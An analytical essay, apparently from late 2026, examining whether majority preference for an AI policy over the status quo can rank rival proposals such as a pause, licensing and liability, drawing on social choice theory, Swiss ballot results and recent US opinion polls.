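# Whether Broad Agreement That a Policy Beats the Status Quo Can Rank Rival AI Policies

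## What does it mean to say that an AI policy beats the status quo?

AI policy is the set of laws, regulations and government programmes meant to shape how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a handful of companies develop at great expense. People who want new rules for these models often make the win-win argument, which holds that legislators should adopt a policy because all or most parties prefer it to the status quo. They say the public would be safer and careful companies would no longer lose business to careless ones.

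*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), for example, opens by criticising the status quo under the heading "no referee, no rulebook, no accountability", then proposes official hazard levels, independent examiners inside the companies, and penalties. The same criticisms could introduce a quite different plan, and there were several in the autumn of 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that members of Congress pressed for measures ranging from a federal evaluation programme to a compulsory "kill switch" after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products could threaten human existence. Each sponsor could say, perhaps truthfully, that their measure was better than doing nothing.

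### Pause, licensing and liability

A pause is a temporary ban on developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill containing one in September 2026. It would halt development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill also goes further than a pause by banning artificial superintelligence outright, with no end date.

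Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain AI systems. OpenAI advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Sanders–Casar bill would introduce a version of licensing once the pause ended, by requiring federal approval before advanced systems are deployed.

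A liability rule makes developers pay for harm after their systems cause it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that comes close to this by placing a duty of care on AI companies. In ordinary negligence law, someone who injures another person by breaching such a duty owes damages. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classifies licensing as prevention and liability as a mixture, since compensation comes after the harm but the prospect of paying it gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

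Advocates of a pause, licensing or liability can all make the win-win argument. A pause that binds every company lets each one hold back without fear of falling behind. Under licensing, the public no longer has to take a developer's word that a model is safe, and a developer that already tests thoroughly has little extra to do. Liability compensates victims and costs a company nothing if its systems do no harm. A legislature could combine the measures, as the Sanders–Casar bill does with a pause and licensing. They become rivals when there are enough votes to pass only one, or when someone argues that one makes the others unnecessary.

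### Four claims inside "nearly everyone prefers it"

The strictest reading of the argument comes from welfare economics. It requires a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A policy fails this test if even one party loses, however small the loss and however many others gain.

Advocates tend to switch between this standard, that every party gains, and three looser ones. The first is that a majority prefers the policy, which a poll can support without showing how much the minority stands to lose. The second is that most organised interests accept the policy, meaning the companies, unions and campaign groups with enough staff and money to follow a bill and obstruct it. The third is that total gains exceed total losses. Economists call this the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come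 out ahead, whether or not they ever pay.

These can differ widely, as in this invented example. Each number is a party's gain or loss from a policy relative to the status quo, and only the two companies have lobbyists.

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Large developer | Startup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| Policy Q | +2 | +2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
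| Policy R | −1 | −1 | −1 | +5 | +5 | +7 |

Policy P makes all four claims true. Policy Q has majority support but fails on the other three. Policy R has the support of both organised parties and a large positive total, but three people out of five would vote against it. If each resident lost 4 under R instead of 1, the companies would support it just as strongly, but the total would drop to −2. Only the claim that every party gains implies the other three. Even a Pareto improvement may lack majority support, if one party gains and the rest are indifferent.

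Claims that organised interests accept a policy deserve the most caution, because the drafting process selects for that acceptance. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which industry had fought hard. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and put duties on the owners of computing clusters. The later California and New York laws are much lighter, and CSIS traces how compulsory outside evaluation was added to both bills and then removed before the final versions. It describes the most widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator agreeable to stakeholders". Drafting a law this way nearly guarantees broad acceptance, so the acceptance is weak evidence of how much good the law does.

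Probably no serious AI policy is a Pareto improvement in the plain sense of making someone better off and no one worse off. *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, opposes licensing regimes that entrench incumbents. Such regimes would leave smaller competitors worse off. A pause costs the leading developers revenue, and liability moves money from developers to victims by design.

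An advocate can reply that the apparent losers gain too. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, said in a statement quoted by Fortune that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". If he is right, an AI company's shareholders gain from a halt along with everybody else, though they may lose money if he is wrong. Whether the policy leaves anyone worse off depends on what would have happened to them without it.

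### The baseline is a forecast

The baseline is what would happen if legislators did not adopt the proposed policy, including changes already under way. The phrase "status quo" suggests present conditions, which are a poor baseline when they are changing month by month.

Advances in AI change the status quo that a policy is compared with. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. No law had changed, but leaving things alone now looked more dangerous. According to CSIS, the White House, which until then had firmly opposed new regulation, briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before release, and in June settled on a voluntary scheme. New legislation also changes the status quo. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states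 were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump warned them not to.

Suppose each party accepts any policy that leaves it at least as well off as the baseline would. If everyone's prospects under the baseline get worse while the policies' results stay the same, every policy that was acceptable before remains acceptable, and others may become acceptable too. A bleak forecast therefore makes the win-win argument easier to make, both for a given measure and for its competitors. On Scholz's forecast, a pause would beat the status quo, and so would any licensing or liability regime strict enough to avert the catastrophe.

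### The laws already in the baseline

Frontier AI is already partly regulated in late 2026. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 under the Act's timetable.

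Of the three state laws, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) notes that the Illinois audits begin only in 2028. Only one of these laws is therefore in force in early December 2026, but the baseline for a federal bill that Congress might pass in 2027 includes all three.

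| Law | Duties apply from | Main duties on developers of the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Evaluate models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; protect whistleblowers |
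| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit |

Coverage is narrow in the United States. According to CSIS, the California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations by developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's heavier duties start at a tenth of that computing power, and its AI Office can designate smaller models for those duties too. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above the American threshold and around fifteen more were between the EU and American thresholds.

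The complaint that there is "no rulebook" is therefore about half right. These laws make a developer publish its safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and chooses the thresholds in it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that this is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Someone who wants the government to set the thresholds will think it a small improvement on self-regulation. Either way, a new federal disclosure rule improves on the status quo only by what it adds to the disclosure states already require.

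The baseline also includes general law. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, points out that negligence, product liability, fraud, consumer protection and civil rights law all apply to harm done with AI. If so, developers are already partly liable, and advocates of a liability statute cannot credit it with the whole benefit of making developers pay. The extent of existing liability is disputed. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* contends that courts struggle to determine fault without agreed safety standards, and that legal protections meant for makers of conventional military equipment can shield AI companies.

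### One federal law against two baselines

The choice of baseline can determine who gains from a policy and whether its net effect is positive. Preemption, in which a federal law replaces state laws on the same matter, is an example. In a hypothetical country, having no AI law is worth 0 to everyone, a weak federal law is worth 2 to residents and −1 to developers, and a set of stricter state laws is worth 4 to residents and −2 to developers. The federal law then overrides the state laws. Compared with no law at all, it gives residents +2 and developers −1, for a net benefit of 1. Compared with the state laws, the same federal law gives residents −2 and developers +1, for a net loss of 1.

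Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June 2026 that raised this problem in practice. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and for three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI development, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan said that it "establishes real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems". Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that it turned the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Both can be right if Trahan is comparing the draft with having no federal standard and Carson is comparing it with the states' existing laws and the ones they might pass next. Those state laws changed within weeks of the draft's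 publication. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reported that the Illinois bill had passed with broad support but was still awaiting a signature on 9 June. By 6 July it was law.

Supporters of preemption would dispute the scores. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that a patchwork of state rules forces a national company to meet the strictest requirement of every state, and it cites a projection that the lack of a uniform federal privacy law costs the American economy $98 to $112 billion a year. If the developers' cost under the state laws is raised from 2 to 5, the federal law has the higher total against either baseline, though residents still lose by the switch. The privacy figure is a doubtful guide to frontier AI, because the California and New York laws exempt small companies and all three states ask for broadly similar documents.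 Curl and Rozenshtein think the California and New York laws are beginning to work as a de facto national standard. If so, residents of states with no AI law of their own could also lose by the switch.

Supporters have a better reply, which is that the state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge them in court. Let *p* be the probability that they survive. On the original scores, the baseline is worth 4*p* to residents on average, against 2 for the federal law, so residents should prefer the federal law if *p* is below one half and oppose it if *p* is above. Developers should do the reverse. Two residents who agree on the merits of both the federal and state laws can still disagree about whether the federal law beats the status quo, because they expect the courts to rule differently.

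## If two policies both beat the status quo, does it follow that one is better?

Suppose everyone agrees on the baseline and prefers a pause, a licensing regime and a liability regime to it. It does not follow that any of the three is better than another. If Anna and Carla are both taller than Ben, Anna may be taller than Carla, shorter, or the same height. Similarly, someone who prefers both licensing and liability to the status quo might choose either over the other. Asking more people whether they prefer each policy to the status quo does not help, because none of them has compared the two policies with each other.

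Social choice theory studies how groups can turn their members' preferences into a decision. We can use it to work out how much we can learn about the choice between rival policies from how many people prefer each one to the status quo.

### Unanimous support for three policies

Three parties rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
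| Party 1 | Pause | Licensing | Liability | Status quo |
| Party 2 | Licensing | Liability | Pause | Status quo |
| Party 3 | Liability | Pause | Licensing | Status quo |

Every policy beats the status quo by three votes to none, so the win-win argument is as strong as it can be for each. But parties 1 and 3 prefer the pause to licensing, parties 1 and 2 prefer licensing to liability, and parties 2 and 3 prefer liability to the pause. These preferences form a majority cycle, so whichever policy the parties adopt, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

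If party 3 swaps its second and third choices, so that it ranks licensing above the pause, licensing beats both of its rivals by two votes to one. Every policy still beats the status quo by three votes to none, so nobody could tell from those votes whether licensing wins or the majority preferences form a cycle.

Economists often rank options by Pareto dominance. Kelly (2019), in *Characterization of the Pareto Social Choice Correspondence*, uses a version in which one option dominates another if everybody prefers it. This leaves two options unranked whenever people disagree about them. In the table, it ranks all three policies above the status quo but doesn't rank them against each other, so all three lie on the Pareto frontier. Kelly remarks that the sets of undominated options are "often too large" to be a desirable way of choosing. They are almost certain to be large in a policy debate,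 because nothing can dominate an option that is somebody's first choice. As long as one party sincerely wants a pause most, dominance cannot rank the pause below licensing, however many other parties prefer licensing.

### Larger and smaller majorities

Real policies rarely have unanimous support, and an advocate might argue that the policy with the larger majority over the status quo is better. For example, 100 voters might compare each of two policies, A and B, with the status quo.

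| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60 | B > A > status quo |
| 30 | A > status quo > B |
| 10 | B > status quo > A |

A beats the status quo by 90 to 10 and B beats it by only 70 to 30, yet B beats A by 70 to 30. B defeats both alternatives, so there is no cycle. The margins against the status quo are misleading because they count the 60 voters who accept both policies equally for A and B, and leave out those voters' preference for B.

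Let *a* be the percentage of voters who prefer A to the status quo, and *b* the percentage who prefer B to it. Only voters who accept A and reject B must prefer A to B. If *a* is larger than *b*, this group is smallest when everyone who accepts B also accepts A, and it then makes up (*a* − *b*)% of the electorate. All the other voters could prefer B. The two percentages therefore guarantee only that at least (*a* − *b*)% of voters prefer A to B, and if *b* is larger, they don't guarantee that any voter does.

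If 90% of voters prefer A to the status quo and 70% prefer B to it, at least 20% must prefer A to B. The share can be exactly 20%. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 70 rank B > A > status quo, 20 rank A > status quo > B, and 10 rank status quo > B > A. B then beats A by 80 to 20. If the 70 and the 10 moved A above B and changed nothing else, A would win by 100 to 0, and the majorities over the status quo would still be 90 and 70.

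When both policies have majority support, *b* is above 50 and *a* is at most 100, so *a* − *b* is below 50 and the margins can never prove that a majority prefers A to B. A more detailed poll showing how many people accept A and reject B would not change this, because those people all belong to the minority that rejects B.

The derivation assumes that voters' preferences are strict (no ties) and transitive (anyone who prefers A to the status quo and the status quo to B also prefers A to B). Without transitivity, even the (*a* − *b*)% guarantee fails. "Don't know" answers also weaken the guarantee, since a respondent who likes A and has no opinion on B widens the gap between the two figures without necessarily preferring A to B. Both questions also need the same baseline. A January poll on licensing and a July poll on a pause may not share one, particularly if a serious AI incident happened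 in between.

A larger margin over the status quo might still be decent evidence that a policy is better, even if it doesn't guarantee it. It is good evidence if the voters who accept both policies, or reject both, split evenly between A and B. The number who accept only A exceeds the number who accept only B by *a* − *b*, and an even split among the other voters adds equally to each side, so A wins head to head by *a* − *b*. If 90% accept A and 70% accept B, A would win by 60 to 40.

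The even split may not hold when one policy is much milder than the other. Suppose the status quo is at 0 on a scale of strictness, a disclosure law is at 2 and licensing is at 6, and each voter prefers the option nearest their own ideal. Voters with ideals above 1 accept disclosure, those above 3 accept licensing, and those above 4 prefer licensing to disclosure. If 90% of voters are above 1, 70% above 3 and 60% above 4, disclosure has the larger majority over the status quo but loses to licensing by 60 to 40. Disclosure's extra support comes from voters who want very little regulation, while most of those who accept both laws prefer licensing.

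### Swiss votes on rival proposals

Swiss voters sometimes compare two proposals with the status quo and with each other on the same ballot. The Swiss government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal* describes the procedure for a vote on 8 March 2026 about protecting cash in the constitution. Voters could say yes to both a citizens' initiative and an official counter-proposal, and a third question asked which they preferred if both passed. In that case, the proposal with more yes votes would not automatically win. Only the counter-proposal passed, with over 73% voting yes, compared with 45.6% for the initiative, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026).

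Four cantonal ballots held on 30 November 2025 can be used to test the even-split assumption. The yes votes and direct preferences below come from the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025). The last column gives the result an even split would have produced.

| Canton and proposals, the more popular one first | Yes votes | Preferred the first proposal head to head | Even-split prediction |
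|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzell Ausserrhoden: new constitution without, or with, voting rights for foreigners | 77.8% and 27.2% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Graubünden: abolish pensions for former ministers, or replace them with temporary payments | 65.4% and 47.2% | 59.6% | 59.1% |
| Lucerne: parliament's childcare law, or the citizens' initiative | 57.3% and 22.5% | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| Geneva: citizens' initiative on dental care, or parliament's counter-proposal | 49.9% and 44.4% | 44.8% | 52.8% |

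The more popular proposal also won the direct comparison in three of the four cantons, but the less popular one won in Geneva. Two of the predictions were within a percentage point. Yes votes look like a fair guide to the direct comparison when the gap is wide and a poor one when it is narrow, though four ballots are not many. Rival win-win arguments create a situation in which both proposals would pass, and that did not happen on any of these ballots.

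*The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern* (Bochsler, 2009) documents a majority cycle in a vote held in the canton of Bern on 28 November 2004. The canton's employees received automatic pay rises. Parliament wanted to make the rises depend on performance, and a "people's amendment" proposed going half as far. Parliament's version beat the status quo by 109,812 votes to 102,796. The status quo beat the people's amendment by 106,832 to 104,144. But the people's amendment beat parliament's version by 106,863 to 101,586. Parliament's version passed because it was the only one with a majority over the status quo.

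Bochsler suspects strategic voting, because the right-wing parties, which wanted the full reform, advised their supporters to rank the halfway version below no reform. If he is right, votes between a policy and the status quo are not always sincere, and a party can damage a rival policy by pretending to prefer the status quo. He also notes that researchers have found very few fully documented cycles. One explanation is that cycles cannot arise when all voters judge the options along a single scale and like each option less the further it is from their ideal. But the disclosure and licensing example meets that condition, and the margins still pointed to the wrong winner, so the rarity of cycles does little to show that margins rank policies reliably.

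### When a ranking does follow

If only one policy beats the status quo, a legislature that refuses to leave a majority worse off can adopt only that one. But a majority may still prefer the policy that failed. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2014) gives an example with 100 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A > status quo > B |
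| 35 | B > A > status quo |
| 40 | status quo > B > A |

A passes with 60 votes and B fails with 35, yet 75 voters prefer B to A. The other 25 prefer A, which is the minimum the bound allows (60 − 35).

The winner here depends on the procedure. A would win under the Swiss rules, and B would win a direct vote between the two policies. The status quo would win if it is treated as an ordinary candidate and the rule breaks the cycle by ignoring the smallest of the three majorities, A's 60 to 40 over the status quo.

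The yes votes determine the head-to-head result only when *a* − *b* is above 50, in which case B must have failed. Appenzell Ausserrhoden barely meets this condition, with a gap of 50.6 points, if blank answers made no difference.

A ranking also follows when a direct comparison shows that one policy dominates. For example, two licensing bills might protect the public equally well, but one gives developers a decision in 30 days and the other takes a year. If every party prefers the faster bill, it dominates the slower one. Yet both bills might have 100% support against the status quo, and anyone who looked only at that support would call them equal. Camps and colleagues acknowledge that the voting rule they propose has this defect, since it can leave two policies tied even though every voter prefers the same one.

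### What Arrow's theorem adds

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining the parties' rankings has limits. Except in the simplest cases, no rule for turning individuals' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can satisfy all the conditions he imposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists these conditions. The rule must work for any coherent set of individual preferences. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. No single person's preferences may always prevail. Finally, the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

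Head-to-head majority voting respects unanimity and independence and has no dictator, but it fails to produce a ranking when there is a cycle. Ranking policies by their margins over the status quo always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but violates independence. In the earlier example, A has 90 votes against the status quo and B has 70. If an AI incident makes the status quo look worse to the 30 voters who rejected B, and they change their ranking to A > B > status quo, B's support rises to 100 and it overtakes A, even though no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Ranking by margins also violates unanimity, as the two licensing bills show.

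One AI policy may still be better than another. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings, not how much each person gains or any evidence about what the policies would do.

A real legislature can nearly always leave things alone. *Arrow's Theorem with a fixed feasible alternative* shows that if one option is available in every decision, a version of Arrow's conditions for choosing an option can all be met at once. But if there are at least three other options and the rule must also treat all voters alike, no rule can meet them all.

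This loophole helps very little, as a rule that uses it shows. Shapiro and Talmon (2019) describe the rule in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* and credit it to the political scientist Jeffrey Richelson. It discards every option that fails to beat the status quo, then lets one voter choose among the rest, with other voters breaking ties in a fixed order. That voter is not quite a dictator, because they cannot impose anything a majority considers worse than the status quo. But if a pause, licensing and liability all beat the status quo, that voter's preference decides among them.

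### The status quo as a filter

In *Social choice and the status quo* (1984), Richelson judged challengers against the status quo so that a vote would never leave a majority worse off than before. Shapiro and Talmon reproduce one of his examples, which has nine voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > status quo > B > C |
| 4 | C > status quo > A > B |
| 2 | B > status quo > C > A |

If each voter names a favourite, C wins with four votes. Yet five of the nine voters prefer the status quo to C, and the status quo also beats A by 6 to 3 and B by 7 to 2. The reforms themselves form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A committee that compared the reforms only with one another could go round this cycle without noticing that it should reject all three.

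Comparison with the status quo is valuable here because it removes bad options. When every option passes, it removes nothing.

Shapiro and Talmon build a general model around this filter. It first discards every policy that does not beat the status quo. If one of the remaining policies beats all the others head to head, that policy wins. In the first 100-voter example, B therefore wins even though A has a larger majority over the status quo. Shapiro and Talmon consider the status quo again only if the remaining policies form a cycle. They consider several ways of breaking the cycle, including keeping the status quo, picking any remaining policy, and picking the remaining policy with the largest majority over the status quo.

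Using the largest majority can have odd results. In this invented electorate, all three AI policies beat the status quo.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | Pause > licensing > liability > status quo |
| 30 | Licensing > liability > status quo > pause |
| 25 | Liability > pause > status quo > licensing |

In a vote against the status quo, the pause gets 70 votes, licensing gets 75 and liability gets 100. Head to head, the pause beats licensing by 70 to 30, licensing beats liability by 75 to 25, and liability beats the pause by 55 to 45. Ranking the policies by their majorities over the status quo puts liability first, although three quarters of the voters prefer licensing to liability.

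Another approach is to ignore the weakest victory in the cycle, an idea that *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) traces to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Here the weakest victory is liability's 55 to 45 win over the pause. Ignoring it leaves the pause undefeated, although the pause has the smallest majority over the status quo of the three policies. Both methods have a rationale, but they choose policies from opposite ends of the ranking by margin over the status quo.

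### Merit or procedure?

Shapiro and Talmon defend the use of margins partly by arguing that people judge a proposal more reliably against the world they know than against another hypothetical world. If a voter gets each comparison wrong with probability *p*, the chance of making no mistake in a cycle of *z* options is (1 − *p*)<sup>*z*</sup>. For three options and a 10% error rate, that is about 73%. But comparing three policies with the status quo also takes three judgements, so the argument works only if people make fewer mistakes in those. This is doubtful for AI policy, where the baseline is a forecast of several years of rapid change. And even if people could judge perfectly whether liability is better than nothing, that would not show whether it is better than licensing.

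If the policies in a cycle have equal majorities over the status quo, Shapiro and Talmon accept an arbitrary choice among them, since voters would be "equally happy" with any of them. But the three parties at the start of this section would not be equally happy. Party 1, for example, would get its first choice if the pause won and its third if liability did. When majorities are equal, the same number of people gain from each policy, but how much each person gains can differ greatly. Keeping the status quo whenever there is a cycle would be worse, because all three parties rank it last. Shapiro and Talmon point out that this rule violates unanimity.

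Condorcet's later work contains a stronger argument for paying attention to margins. As Camps and colleagues recount, he came to think it more important to be sure of electing someone worthy than to have a small chance of electing the worthiest. They illustrate this with an electorate in which 500,001 voters accept both policies and prefer A, while 500,000 accept only B. A wins head to head by a single vote. But everyone prefers B to the status quo, while A leaves 500,000 people worse off than before by their own judgement. Many people would choose B to spare half the population a loss, a reason that has nothing to do with voting procedure.

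The number of people who reject a policy is therefore relevant to its merits, at least if they judge their own interests correctly. How much it matters depends on what they stand to lose and whether they have any right to keep what the baseline gives them. A developer that loses the freedom to release untested models may have a weaker complaint than a person who loses legal protection. The number is least useful where the win-win argument is strongest. If everyone prefers each of a pause, licensing and liability to the status quo, nobody rejects any of them, so the number cannot rank them.

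## What do people choose when rival AI policies are set against each other?

Pollsters usually ask whether people support an AI policy, and less often ask them to choose between two. As the voting examples above showed, support for each of two policies rarely determines which one a majority would pick, so only the choice questions provide direct evidence of how rival policies rank. Several surveys from late 2025 and 2026 included such questions, and the answers differ a good deal from what the support figures alone would suggest.

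### Support for one measure at a time

Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked over 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill in September 2026. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that 68% supported a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. Because the question combined two policies, the result does not show how many people support the pause alone. The reported figures also do not compare the bill with a rival policy.

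Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. That is 18 points more support than a pause received, but it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the policies themselves, because one pollster questioned likely voters and the other questioned all adults, and only Quinnipiac's question is known to have mentioned a drawback.

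Rival measures can both win majorities in a single survey. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third supported both. They may want a pause followed by slow development, or prefer either to the current pace.

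Other questions don't name a policy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, taken on 24–28 September 2026. 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both polls measure opinion of the status quo, so advocates of a pause, licensing or liability could all cite them.

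Even on such a simple question, the answers a poll offers can affect its results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% of adults held that view in February 2026, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. But 16% said they were not sure, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. The AP-NORC figures leave only about 3% without an opinion. Views may have shifted in the seven months between the polls, but it seems likely that many people with no firm view choose "about right" unless "not sure" is offered. Two policies' margins over the status quo are hard to compare if they come from polls that treat undecided people differently.

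### Standards against a pause

The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that conducts polls on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies on 10 and 11 June 2026. It published the questions and results in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Three of the questions used the same three options, two at a time:

- Under "no regulation", the makers of AI models would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
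- Under a "ban", building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research proved that they would be safe. This is a pause in all but name.
- Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to apply safety and security standards to their most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control.

The institute also asked three questions about building data centres in the respondent's community.

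| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Pause, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Safety standards, or pause | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Data centre with AI guardrails, or with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| No data centre, or one with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Data centre with AI guardrails, or no data centre | 47% | 38% | 15% |

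In both groups, safety standards beat both alternatives and the pause beats no regulation, so there is no majority cycle. Democrats chose the pause over no regulation by 73% to 11%, but preferred standards to the pause by 64% to 26%. The share of all voters choosing the pause fell from 63% to 21% when standards replaced no regulation as the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's report on its survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), interprets the 63% as mostly "a refusal of the unregulated alternative". That seems right, and it may also apply to the 68% in the Data for Progress poll.

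The respondents came from an opt-in panel of people who had volunteered to take online surveys. The institute weighted the answers by sex, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave a margin of error of 4.2 points, but weighting cannot correct for every way volunteers differ from other voters. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results. YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the check would probably miss any problem that such panels share. Still, only a very unrepresentative panel would turn a close contest into 66% against 21%.

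### The data-centre result

Voters prefer a local ban on data centres by 57% to 21% when the alternative is a centre with no AI rules, but they prefer a centre with guardrails to a ban by 47% to 38%. The wording of the ban is identical in both questions. An opponent of data centres and a developer could each truthfully cite one of these results as support.

For AI systems, 78% of voters chose guardrails over no regulation and 63% chose the ban over no regulation, a gap of 15 points. For data centres, the figures were 73% and 57%, a gap of 16 points. When voters chose directly between guardrails and the ban, guardrails led by 45 points for AI systems and only 9 for data centres. If the people who accept both options had split evenly, guardrails would have led by about 15 and 16 points. The comparisons with no regulation correctly predicted that guardrails would win both times, but not that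 the lead would be much larger for AI systems.

Given the poll's stated margin of error, the 9-point lead is also uncertain by roughly 8 points in either direction. Nearly all of the lead comes from Republicans, who chose the regulated centre by 54% to 29%, while Democrats split 44% to 44% and independents 42% to 41%. The AI Policy Institute's press summary, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, incorrectly calls the 47% "majority support".

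The institute's report also states that majorities of both parties, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those percentages come from the question in which both options allowed a data centre to be built. When voters could refuse one, only 44% of Democrats chose the regulated centre. The report counted respondents who had rejected unregulated data centres as accepting regulated ones, which is the same mistake as treating a policy's victory over the status quo as a victory over its rivals.

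### What the options assumed

The "no regulation" option is weaker than the law in June 2026, which already included California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and ordinary negligence law. Someone content with those laws should still reject an option that puts all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The 78% who chose standards therefore include an unknown number who might have preferred to leave the law as it was.

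Supporters of a pause could object to the description of the guardrails. Respondents read that companies would have to include safeguards "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". A pause has much less to offer if such safeguards work, but many of its supporters want one because they think nobody yet knows how to build them. The institute writes, in its report's summary of the case for regulation, that keeping AI under human control "remains an unsolved problem". The 66% may have been comparing a pause with a law that works, though a legislature can't be sure that its law will.

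Opponents of both policies can also object to how the questions were asked. The institute's report describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of these three contains no argument against any option, such as slower medical research, lost revenue or competition with China. The published toplines also list the winning option second in all six questions in the table. The institute says it used neutral ordering. The order of the options could hardly explain a 45-point lead, though it might matter for a 9-point lead.

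In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed. This is close to a conditional pause, yet it got about four times the support that the pause got when voters chose between it and standards. The policies differ, since the statement covers only AI smarter than humans and the pause covers everything more powerful than existing systems. The format probably also contributed to the gap, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements and agreeing with this one did not require them to reject another policy.

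The institute counts eight questions in the survey about federal oversight of advanced AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The questions differed in substance as well as wording, since some concerned voluntary testing and others mandatory standards. But because support varied by 19 points within one survey on one broad subject, a gap of a few points between two separate polls is weak evidence for ranking a pause above or below licensing.

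### Slowing down and stopping

Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. If everyone voted in a direct choice between these two, stopping would need nearly nine in ten of the remaining 23% to win. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

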